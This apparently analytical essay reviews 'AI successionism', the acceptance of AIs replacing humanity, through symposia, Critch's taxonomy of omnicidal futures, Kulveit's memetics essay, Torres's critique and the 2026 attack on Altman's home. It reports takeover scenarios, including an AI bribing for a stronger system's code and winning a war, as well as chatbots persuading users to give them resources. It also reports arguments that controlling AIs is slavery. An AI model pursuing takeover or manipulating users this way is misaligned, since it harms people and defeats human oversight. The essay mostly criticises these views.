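The research organisation Forethought made a more careful case in 2026 for handing control to AIs that pursue the good. It argued that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential by default, so a handover only has to do better than that. It also argued that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, so strange values aren't a danger specific to AI. Its third argument was that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we could reflect perfectly.

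The point about reflection is the best answer to the fear that a successor's values would be alien. But it supports asking AIs for advice at least as strongly as it supports obeying them. If AIs reach the conclusions we would reach ourselves, they should be able to persuade us, unless we can't follow the reasoning.

### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

Faggella has held gatherings to discuss these ideas. Wired covered a "Worthy Successor" symposium in June 2025, at a San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The reporter Sigal Samuel attended another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The event was invitation-only, and she had to agree not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers.

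Faggella told the audience they could tie their morals "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and they applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Some guests worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and others at think tanks that, according to Samuel, directly shape the US government's AI policy.

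About two dozen of them went on to a hotel balcony for drinks. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, after which people should take it "off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said cheerfully that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with nobody making it through, because AIs had learned from human writing and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on.

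Because of the reporting conditions, readers can't find out who he was or whether he has any say in what his company builds. Samuel calls successionism "highly influential", and the guest list is some evidence for that. But some of the people she met did not call themselves successionists, and Carson attended without agreeing.

### Merger, gradual change and replacement

The guests on that balcony wanted different things. Samuel distinguishes transhumanists, who want to upgrade humans and preserve some version of them, from posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They would consider an artificial successor only if something like an incurable virus were about to wipe us out anyway.

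| Proposal | People alive now | Humanity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Add machine parts or move into machines | Continues in a new form | Moravec's brain surgery |
| Gradual voluntary change | Live out their lives and have artificial children | Dwindles over centuries | Shiller |
| Outright replacement | May die or lose all control | Ends | What the researcher on the balcony would accept |
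| Successor as insurance | Die from some other cause | Ends, but something carries on its values | Lavazza and Vilaça |

The boundaries depend on who gets to take part. If the biologist's merger included only ten thousand people, the other eight billion would have good reason to call it a replacement.

### Bigotry, bondage and the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom"

Successionists also think their opponents are dangerous. The mildest charge they make is prejudice. Page's "speciesist" is the famous version, but Shiller makes a similar point more politely, finding "something selfish" in the fear of AI and comparing attachment to our own species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

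Partiality isn't always bigotry, though. A mother who feeds her own child first isn't prejudiced against the neighbours' children, but it would be monstrous for her to poison them to get more food. Similarly, a person can want humanity to continue and still believe that an AI's suffering matters.

A more serious charge is that controlling AIs enslaves them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton warned in Toronto against holding AI agents to an inferior status and suggested that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors. Samuel reports that successionists think it is wrong to keep AIs down, or even to align them with human values. If an AI has experiences and wants to be free, controlling it could be slavery. That would be a strong reason to give such AIs rights or not to build them, but it wouldn't be a reason for humans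 to disappear, just as abolishing slavery didn't require anyone to die out.

*Experience beats knowledge*, an article in the National University of Singapore's NUS News, also quotes Sutton as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which he fears could become authoritarian. He wants humans and AIs to cooperate without anyone in charge. His fear is reasonable, since Yudkowsky's plan would have governments track every specialised chip sold. But cooperation on equal terms lasts only while neither side can ignore the other, and Sutton expects the most intelligent agents to end up with the power.

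The most serious charge is that permanent human rule would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's broad sense, because minds greater than ours could hold nearly all of the future's possible value. Faggella mocks such rule as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". The commenter who defended Faggella adds that human control might cause enormous suffering among AIs, or that humans might fall into permanent totalitarianism.

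This charge is harder to dismiss than the others because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it holds only if human control is permanent. If humans stayed in charge for a century and could then change their minds, little would be lost, whereas a handover to AI might be irreversible. Successionists who fear locking in the wrong values should therefore fear a hasty succession at least as much as a slow one. The same commenter wants humanity to think for a long time before deciding what comes next.

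### Value to someone

Samuel's own answer to the successionists is that "value isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point; it's always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. Sutton asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe", but on Samuel's account nobody has that point of view. By her reasoning, the universe loses nothing if humans stay, and neither does an AI that is never built.

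Shiller could reply that the people of 2200 don't exist yet either, and we still shouldn't ruin the climate for them. Samuel might say that people alive now already care about them, because they want their grandchildren to do well. But if our duty depends on people caring, a generation that didn't care would be free to wreck the planet, and most of us think that would be wrong.

*Alignment and succession* defends a similar principle it calls "territoriality", the idea that you are allowed to protect yourself and have your own goals, even if someone has "proved" that another creature would be a better use of your atoms. A commenter objected that AIs could also be territorial and claim the whole universe on the same grounds. The objection holds for the essay's principle, but Samuel's gives AIs less basis for such a claim. If conscious AIs exist one day, they will be someone too, and their lives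 will have value to them. We and they would then owe each other decent treatment.

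## 2024 to 2026: acceptance of human replacement described as omnicide

The term "successionist" comes from an opponent of the view, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2024 he published an essay explaining why he expected humanity to die out, and he called one of the causes "successionism". He defined the word more narrowly than most people now do. Critch's successionists expect machines to "lead to human extinction during our lifetimes" and accept this. Derek Shiller doesn't fit that definition, because the voluntary replacement of humanity he proposes would take about a thousand years.

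### Six attitudes that lead to acceptance

Critch wrote that he had met a surprising number of people, many of them AI developers, who seemed okay with human extinction if it served some other goal. He listed six attitudes that can lead someone to accept human extinction.

| Attitude | What the person thinks | What extinction is to them |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism or tribalism | I'll die anyway, and my own goals or my group's come first | A side effect |
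| Shortsightedness | Only the goal in front of me matters | Something they ignore |
| Misanthropy | Humanity is harmful and deserves to end | The aim |
| Sacrificial transhumanism | A transhumanist future is worth losing humanity for | A price |
| Romance with AI | It would be beautiful to give way to an artificial loved one | A sacrifice |
| "AI parentism" | AIs are our children and should inherit the world | The normal course of things |

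Only the misanthrope wants humans gone. The shortsighted person hardly fits Critch's definition, because someone who never looks past the next goal hasn't foreseen extinction, let alone accepted it.

Critch groups these people together because they can cooperate without agreeing on anything or even saying what they believe. For example, a misanthrope and a man in love with his chatbot could invest in the same robot factory. But the grouping makes it harder to work out what to do about them, because a tax or liability law that might change the behaviour of an owner who cares only about profit would not persuade someone who thinks humanity deserves to die.

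### An economy that no longer needs people

Critch divides industries into two groups. The first, which includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, is enough to build and maintain machines. The second, which includes farming, health care, education and entertainment, serves people and isn't needed to run machines. Once AI can do all the work in the first group, an automated mine can sell metal to an automated factory, which sells robots back to the mine, without human workers who need food. Critch expects this machine economy to grow while the industries that serve people shrink, until pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict causes human extinction.

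Obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because it would help whoever controls it, and some of those people won't mind. Critch thinks that 1 to 10% of humans will go along with the process, and that it will make them more powerful until they die too.

A small minority could quickly gain economic power. If people who don't mind human replacement owned 5% of the economy, and their businesses grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of it in about thirteen years. But this assumes that everyone else does nothing to stop them, despite controlling nearly all the land, courts and armies at the start. One reader of the essay objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The reader thought the difficulty was getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on which policies would stop it, and that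 AI could help with both.

Critch's estimates leave little room for such help. He put the chance of AGI arriving before the end of 2029 at 80%. He gave humanity an 85% chance of dying out: 35% from losing control of one of the first AGIs, and 50% from the gradual process, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s.

The two figures can be added because the 50% covers only futures in which people keep control of the first AGIs. Those futures make up 65% of the total, so Critch thought people would have about a 77% chance of dying out even if they kept that control. That is very high for a process that would take years and happen in plain sight, and he doesn't explain in the essay how he arrived at it. His main evidence that people would let it happen was what colleagues had told him in conversation, which readers can't check.

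He proposes building up the industries that serve people, because a company whose customers have to be alive has a commercial reason to lobby for keeping them alive. He favours health care most, and co-founded a company in it. But if machines do all the paid work, people can't buy health care unless they own some of the machines or a government gives them an income, so who gets the machines' profits matters more than the number of hospitals.

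### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Critch's forecast requires acceptance to spread at least a little. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote a 2025 paper on how humanity might gradually lose control of its economy and politics, thinks it will. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) starts from the discomfort of people who build AI. They know the argument that it could kill everyone, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. They are also sad that machines may soon outdo everything they are proud of. They dread catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

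A belief that relieves this strain will tend to spread whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves all of it by casting the builder as a hero on the right side of history and the future as good even without humans. Kulveit notes that less drastic beliefs, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", also relieve it and are more common. He adds that chatbots can now spread ideas too. A chatbot that claims to be conscious may trigger people's protective instincts and lead them to campaign for AI rights.

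Kulveit says he won't look into whether successionist views are true, but he calls them "both false and dangerous" and leaves his reasons for an appendix. This is awkward because a comforting belief can easily be true. A widow may believe her husband died without pain because she couldn't bear to think otherwise, and the hospital's records may show she is right.

The comfort makes her belief useless as evidence. If AI developers would come to believe in successionism whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them do is no evidence for it. But their arguments are no weaker than before. Shiller's comparison with climate change, for example, is no worse because an anxious engineer finds it soothing.

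The same explanation also fits other beliefs. It is comforting to believe that nothing could be more valuable than humans, and people who think they are saving the world from AI can see themselves as heroes too. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this point in a comment, saying that someone could write a pretty similar essay about AI safety. He thought it bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and he saw Kulveit's essay as a new weapon in the fight between the two camps. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same worries about beliefs in AI doom and had notes for a post about them.

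In the discussion under Kulveit's essay, one participant felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition". Another defended it, arguing that survival requires winning, winning involves fighting, and fighting requires good ammunition.

Kulveit's theory makes a testable prediction. He expects the strain to be greatest for people closest to AGI, both in time and in their social circles, so successionism should be most common inside the big labs and should grow as AI improves. A survey that found this wouldn't confirm the theory, because people who already like the idea of artificial successors may be more likely to take jobs there. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again some years later.

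Kulveit's arguments in the appendix are better than his psychological ones. He observes that successionists often defend the mild claim that some kind of succession might someday be good, then treat this as support for whatever kind is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. He also warns against confusing persuasiveness with wisdom. Some versions of ChatGPT have persuaded users to give them resources and argue for AI rights, but few people would want those versions to run the world. He allows that a wiser humanity might someday choose to hand over control. But he thinks force and trickery are the main ways to bring succession about, since most people want their children to inherit the future.

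### Preferring one's own kind

Some opponents of succession think loyalty, such as wanting one's children to inherit the future, is reason enough to defend humanity. The writer who imagined llamas taking over from chimpanzees concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory in which only biological humans matter, but wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise their own family to make room for smarter, kinder people, and feels much the same about humanity.

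Readers have no reason to prefer this writer's family to their own, but nearly everyone has someone they would refuse to see replaced. These separate loyalties give people a shared interest in humanity's survival.

A racist could use the same argument, saying that he has no theory about his race being superior and merely prefers his own kind. The writer describes the preference as hardwired by biology, but that doesn't justify it, because people ought to resist many of their inborn urges. One commenter admitted to a hardwired preference for hurting anyone who vigorously opposes him, which he works very hard to set aside.

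The obvious reply is that loyalty can guide whom you help but doesn't permit you to harm anyone else. This rules out most racism, but not the milder racism of someone who would never hurt anyone and only wants his race to remain the majority in his country forever. His wish looks a lot like wanting humanity to stay in charge.

The difference is that the people he wants to keep in the minority already exist. They have as much claim to the country's future as he does, and he could get his way only by interfering with where they live or how many children they have. An AI that hasn't been built has no claim on anyone. We also know that people of every race can suffer and fall in love, but we don't know whether AIs can.

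Loyalty is therefore a good reason to refuse to build a successor, but a much worse one for denying power to conscious AIs that already exist, because they would be in the position of the racist's neighbours. Humans would need another argument for that, such as that an AI able to copy itself a million times overnight shouldn't get a million votes.

An appeal to loyalty also can't persuade someone who doesn't feel it. But a person who doesn't care whether humanity continues still has no right to end humanity for everyone who does.

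### Five ways for everyone to die

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use "omnicide" for any event that kills all or almost all humans. They wrote the taxonomy to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction. They sort the possibilities by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, who, and tell a story about each.

| Who intends to kill | What happens |
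|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. |
| States | Governments program drone fleets to strike back automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each strike sets off another, and the war kills almost everyone. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with their own governments. One company releases a lethal germ and keeps the vaccine for its staff, as a bargaining chip. |
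| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works, then carry it out. |
| An AI | A social media AI obtains the code of a more capable system through a bribe. The two AIs win a world war and later use the surviving humans as raw material. |

Violent successionists appear in only one of these stories. In that story, some of the individuals who attack humanity want a "fresh start" for AI without humanity's flaws, while others want revenge, an end to suffering, or power.

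The scenario in which nobody intends to kill resembles the gradual process in Critch's 2024 essay, which he blamed on people who foresee extinction and accept it. Here, he and Tsimerman classify the result as unintentional, even though they write that many people accept the process as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. By Critch's later standard, a person can accept human extinction without intending to kill anyone.

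Critch and Tsimerman are less forgiving when someone means to kill only a few people. If a state attacks its neighbour and the war ends up killing everyone, they call all the deaths intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which usually deals with a gunman who aims at one person and hits another. It is a stretch to apply that doctrine to billions of people who die after years of automated escalation that nobody can stop. Starting the war might be a terrible crime, but it is different from trying to end the human race.

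Their definition also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody would be killed. They apologise in case leaving it out is a moral failing. The exclusion is reasonable, and it means that Shiller's proposal isn't omnicide under their definition.

Someone can think Shiller's future would be terrible without calling it killing. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes it is always a harm to be born, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with an individual remaining celibate but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He objected to the empty future that would follow, which on his view would be an enormous loss even if everyone died peacefully.

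### Wanting, accepting, risking and predicting deaths

No international court can try anyone for omnicide under that name. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a convention against it, on the grounds that new technologies could let many states, and even small groups, destroy humanity on their own. The convention would make the intentional destruction of humanity a crime separate from genocide and crimes against humanity. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and someone who set out to destroy all of humanity might not have that intent.

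The word "omnicide" raises a problem about intent in the AI dispute. Criminal liability usually depends on both what a person did and their state of mind at the time. The details vary between countries, but the main distinctions are roughly these.

| State of mind | Example | If the person's act kills someone |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the death | A poisoner | Murder |
| Doesn't want it but is practically certain of it | A man who blows up a plane to collect insurance on its cargo | Murder in most places |
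| Knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason | A driver racing through a crowded street | Usually manslaughter, sometimes murder |
| Predicts it but takes no part | A reporter who warns that a bridge will collapse | No crime |

Very few people want everyone dead. One fringe group, the Gaia Liberation Front, has called for exterminating humanity with engineered germs to protect the environment. Journalists sometimes put successionists in the same category. Landymore's article is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but it describes people who are "pretty okay with" that outcome rather than hoping for it.

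"Accepting" deaths is harder to classify, because the word covers both the man who blows up the plane and someone who hears about the explosion and doesn't mind. The researcher on the hotel balcony in New York, who was okay with no humans making it through, could be like either of them. If he launched a system that he was certain would kill everyone, neither his cheerfulness about it nor his having a different goal would be a defence. If he only holds an opinion, he hasn't killed anyone. Critch's definition of successionism includes him in both cases.

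People who would be horrified by human extinction can still be accused of risking it, which is a separate charge from accepting it. According to Tom's Hardware, the safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% also accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In legal terms, that is an accusation of recklessness. A developer who dreads extinction but builds a system that he thinks has a 10% chance of causing it may be closer to committing manslaughter than a philosopher who writes essays welcoming extinction. That depends on whether the developer has a good enough reason to take the risk, which accelerationists and safety advocates dispute.

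A law against intentional omnicide wouldn't cover that developer. Nobody would be left to hold a trial after a successful omnicide, so prosecutors could only charge people with attempting it or preparing for it, and an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime. The law might stop a terrorist who planned to kill everyone, but keeping a well-meaning company from taking too many chances would require ordinary safety rules, with penalties that apply long before anyone dies.

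"Omnicide" is a fair word for some possible results of building AI. But calling someone omnicidal accuses them of wanting everyone dead or of knowingly causing everyone's death, and most successionists have said or done nothing to justify that accusation.

### Torres's charge against safety advocates

Émile Torres thinks the attention to successionists lets a much larger group escape criticism. In October 2026 Torres called the term "AI successionism" dangerously misleading because it implies that only successionists want humanity replaced. According to Torres, many safety advocates object to successionism only because they want a different replacement. They want posthumans who are transformed versions of us, whereas successionists would accept machines that displace us like an invasive species on an island. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres describes people who claim to care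 deeply about avoiding human extinction as "no less set on eliminating our species".

Torres was once on the inside. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), they write that they belonged from 2009 to 2019 to what they call the TESCREAL movement, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism and longtermism. The argument against AI safety appears in *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026), and goes roughly like this:

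1. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a vast future full of digital posthumans.
2. Never building the technology for that future would therefore be an existential catastrophe too.
3. Early AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky wanted "aligned" AI, meaning AI that doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Aligned AI is therefore AI that brings the posthuman future about.
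5. Ordinary humans would not survive long in that future.
6. The traditional aims of AI safety are therefore broadly "pro-extinctionist".

Torres is right that many of the field's founders hoped for a posthuman future and saw safe superintelligence as the way to get there. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the two men don't oppose building superintelligence as such. The book's title refers to building it in the near future. A reader who joined their campaign in order to keep the world human forever might feel misled.

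But someone can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans gone, just as a couple can want a second child without wanting to lose the first. Torres's charge is also about the field's traditional aims, which newer recruits needn't share. A parent who signs a petition because she doesn't want AI to kill her children isn't committed to what Bostrom meant in 2002.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres's main case for calling these ideologies dangerous centres on their supporters' fondness for wild thought experiments. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in people finding hope and purpose in building a better world.

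The main reply to Torres is that voluntary transformation isn't killing. Even in Torres's summary, Scott Alexander's preferred future transforms only "those who want to be transformed". If everyone chose to become something else in small steps, *Homo sapiens* would end without anyone dying. When a species disappears by evolving into another, palaeontologists call it pseudoextinction. The writer who defends loyalty to our own kind would accept even a much faster version of this inside a computer, if the simulated people were really people and every generation lived full lives.

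That last condition matters because if scanning a brain destroys it and the result is only a copy, someone who uploads their mind has died, however happy the copy is. It still wouldn't be murder, since they chose it, but a company that sold the service as immortality would be seriously at fault. Torres reports that Sam Altman has already signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon.

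An interview with the investor Peter Thiel shows how easily people can mistake a wish for transformation for a wish for extinction. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares this vision with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists. The hesitation was alarming, but Thiel described people living on in a different form. The comparison with eugenics would be much stronger if he wanted to force the change on anyone.

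Torres's best argument is the prediction that posthumans would not keep ordinary humans around for long, since anyone who refused to change would consume resources that posthumans could put to better use.

One answer is that posthumans would need very little energy to keep us alive. Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If posthumans surrounded the Sun with solar-powered computers, as Torres imagines, they could leave us all the sunlight we get now and lose almost nothing. They would also have started out as humans and, unlike a machine built from scratch, might have parents and friends who refused to join them.

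Neither point is a guarantee. Sailors could easily have spared the dodo, but they and their animals wiped it out. Torres's argument about power is also stronger than their argument about killing. Torres describes a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences. Nobody would have to die in that future, but humans might have no way to take the power back if the machines turned out to be less virtuous than they seemed.

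People who refused to become posthuman could end up in the same position. One commenter on Critch's essay wants some humans to enhance themselves to keep up with AI, and expects most of the others to become "wards of the state", at the mercy of the enhanced humans and the machines. The commenter means these people no harm, but they would have no way to stop the enhanced humans or the machines from harming them.

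## Mid-2025 to December 2026: dismissals, demands for exclusion and violence

Until mid-2025, calling someone a threat to humanity rarely had consequences for that person, but over the next eighteen months it began to. An AI company parted with an employee over his opinions, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, and campaigners asked governments and courts to keep certain people or companies away from advanced AI.

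Some people objected to what a rival believed, some to what he had done, and others to a danger that would exist whatever he believed.

### Two departures from xAI

While working at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, Michael Druggan used his X account to defend the idea of AI succeeding humanity, even if humans died out. He soon announced that he no longer worked there because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy", according to AI Frontiers.

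By his account, he lost his job for a belief, and he didn't mention doing anything wrong at work. An employer could still worry about him, since someone who doesn't care whether humans survive a powerful system has less reason to build it carefully. But dismissing people for their posts teaches their colleagues to keep quiet. AI Frontiers suggests that this has already happened, which would make the view harder to find and debate.

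xAI also faces the opposite complaint. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that an engineer, Devin Kim, is suing the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns about its chatbot's safety to the leadership. His case has nothing to do with extinction. If his allegations are true, xAI fired him for raising concerns, which most people would want an engineer to do.

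### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

In September 2025 the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the biblical enemy of Christ whose rise marks the beginning of the end of the world.

Thiel said in the first lecture that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries, but in this one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Gizmodo, he added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work he had once helped to fund. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes the second lecture, in which he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. He did not say that Yudkowsky was the Antichrist.

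His argument went roughly like this:

1. The Antichrist will rise by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety".
2. Frightened people will accept a single government strong enough to keep the peace everywhere.
3. Whoever captures that government will rule the world, and nobody will have anywhere to escape to.
4. People who want a world authority to stop dangerous science are therefore preparing the way for him.

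*EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views for effective altruists, adds that he fears a stagnant global state and sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

Without the theology, Thiel's argument is a reasonable worry about lock-in. A government that could find and stop every large training run would have a lot of power and might keep it after the danger had passed. But countries can ban one thing by treaty without forming one state, as they did with biological weapons. Thiel's examples are also poor. Yudkowsky was willing to consider exempting biology from his shutdown, so he does not want to stop all science. A few months after the lectures, Bostrom published a paper that some readers took as an argument for hurrying AI development.

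A bigger problem is that nobody accused could disprove the charge. *EA as Antichrist* quotes Thiel saying that the Antichrist probably presents as "a great humanitarian" and "an effective altruist". By that reasoning, a safety advocate who gives half her income to malaria charities looks more suspicious for doing so.

Thiel did not ask anyone to act against the people he named. According to Reason, he refused to offer a "systematic formula" for fighting the Antichrist and told his listeners to think and choose for themselves. He condemned people for what they advocate and for where he thinks it leads, but did not exclude them from anything. In a reply quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, Yudkowsky said that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. Thiel repeated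 the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he has also co-written two essays on the theme for a Catholic-leaning conservative journal.

### The attack on Altman's home

The first serious threat of violence came from the edge of the protest movement. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had belonged to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. They wanted to break the law in protest, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American counterpart, told Fortune that she "kicked them out". They founded a rival group, Stop AI, in 2024.

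In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and five months later he was still missing. In *You can't trust violence*, a safety advocate recalls phoning AI companies at the time to warn their security teams about him.

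In the federal *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. At around 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a three-part document.

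The first part, "Your Last Warning", said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". The second part discussed "our impending extinction" and the danger he saw in AI. The third was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived.

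If the document is genuine, its author wanted to exclude AI executives from life itself, because of the risk he thought their work created.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The most serious state charges are two counts of attempted murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press (2026), and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI's dangers. Rodríguez's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July she said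 he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

A man can be psychotic and still have a political motive. His fears have to come from somewhere, and in 2026 AI was an easy source of them.

### The blame for the attack

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed the way people talk about AI. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such thoughts had consequences. He said "doomers" had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction. The commentary site Garry's List also blamed the press, complaining that the journalist Ezra Klein had given Yudkowsky "a megaphone".

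Krishnan's charge gets the logic wrong, because Yudkowsky argues that only states can stop superintelligence and that private attacks would achieve nothing.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made a better version of the charge when she told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. That could be true even if the apocalyptic talk is also true. If an engineer warns a town that its dam is about to burst, someone may panic and attack the dam's owner. That risk is a reason for her to choose her words carefully and tell people what they can usefully do, but she should still warn them.

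It is also unclear who would have to stop talking. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* points out that AI executives had spent years telling the public their products might end the world. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he later described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". The man who attacked Altman's house could have learned to fear extinction from Altman's own statements, even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky.

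Wright thinks neither Yudkowsky nor anyone at OpenAI is morally responsible for the crime. But if people speculate about its causes, he sees no reason to leave out the impression that rich men are keeping the argument from getting a fair hearing. His example is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million to a campaign group that fights AI regulation. This explanation is as speculative as Krishnan's, because both depend on what the attacker was thinking.

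Lehane wanted critics to restrain themselves because he considered their speech risky, but he did not propose silencing anyone by law. His colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected that it was bad for public debate to lump all AI critics together as "doomers" and suggest they shouldn't voice their concerns. Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. The label can shut people out of the debate even without a formal rule. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June that "doomer" had become "an extremely effective insult" in Washington policy debates, and that it put young people off working on safety.

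The safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and left when told it would.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the most detail. The man had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. According to PauseAI, the alternative to peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That is plausible, though this man evidently did not find a peaceful way to act through PauseAI's server in those two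 years.

Duffy quotes online posts that called the attack "justified" and its perpetrator a hero. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told her that it is not unusual for movements like this one to produce a "radical flank", and that such outbursts can make the moderates more credible. PauseAI could therefore gain influence from an attack it sincerely condemns.

### Hendrycks's case against utilitarians

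Five months later, a prominent safety advocate asked the government to act against people inside AI companies because of their moral philosophy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 extinction statement. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* appeared in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026. Its argument from total utilitarianism to human replacement has five steps:

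1. Wellbeing, meaning pleasure minus suffering, counts equally whoever has it, so humans get no special preference.
2. AIs may become sentient, or able to feel pleasure and pain.
3. They could then be far more numerous than humans and get more pleasure from each watt of power.
4. The way to produce the most wellbeing would be to give AIs all the resources, even if humans had to go without.
5. If human survival ever got in the way of such a future, a utilitarian might accept extinction, or at least the risk of it.

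Philosophers have long argued against utilitarianism with a similar case, a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure out of everything that the theory tells us to give it everything we have. Hendrycks thinks AIs could be real utility monsters. He criticises Bostrom and Carl Shulman for giving such creatures the friendlier name "super-beneficiaries" in a paper on how humans might share the world with digital minds.

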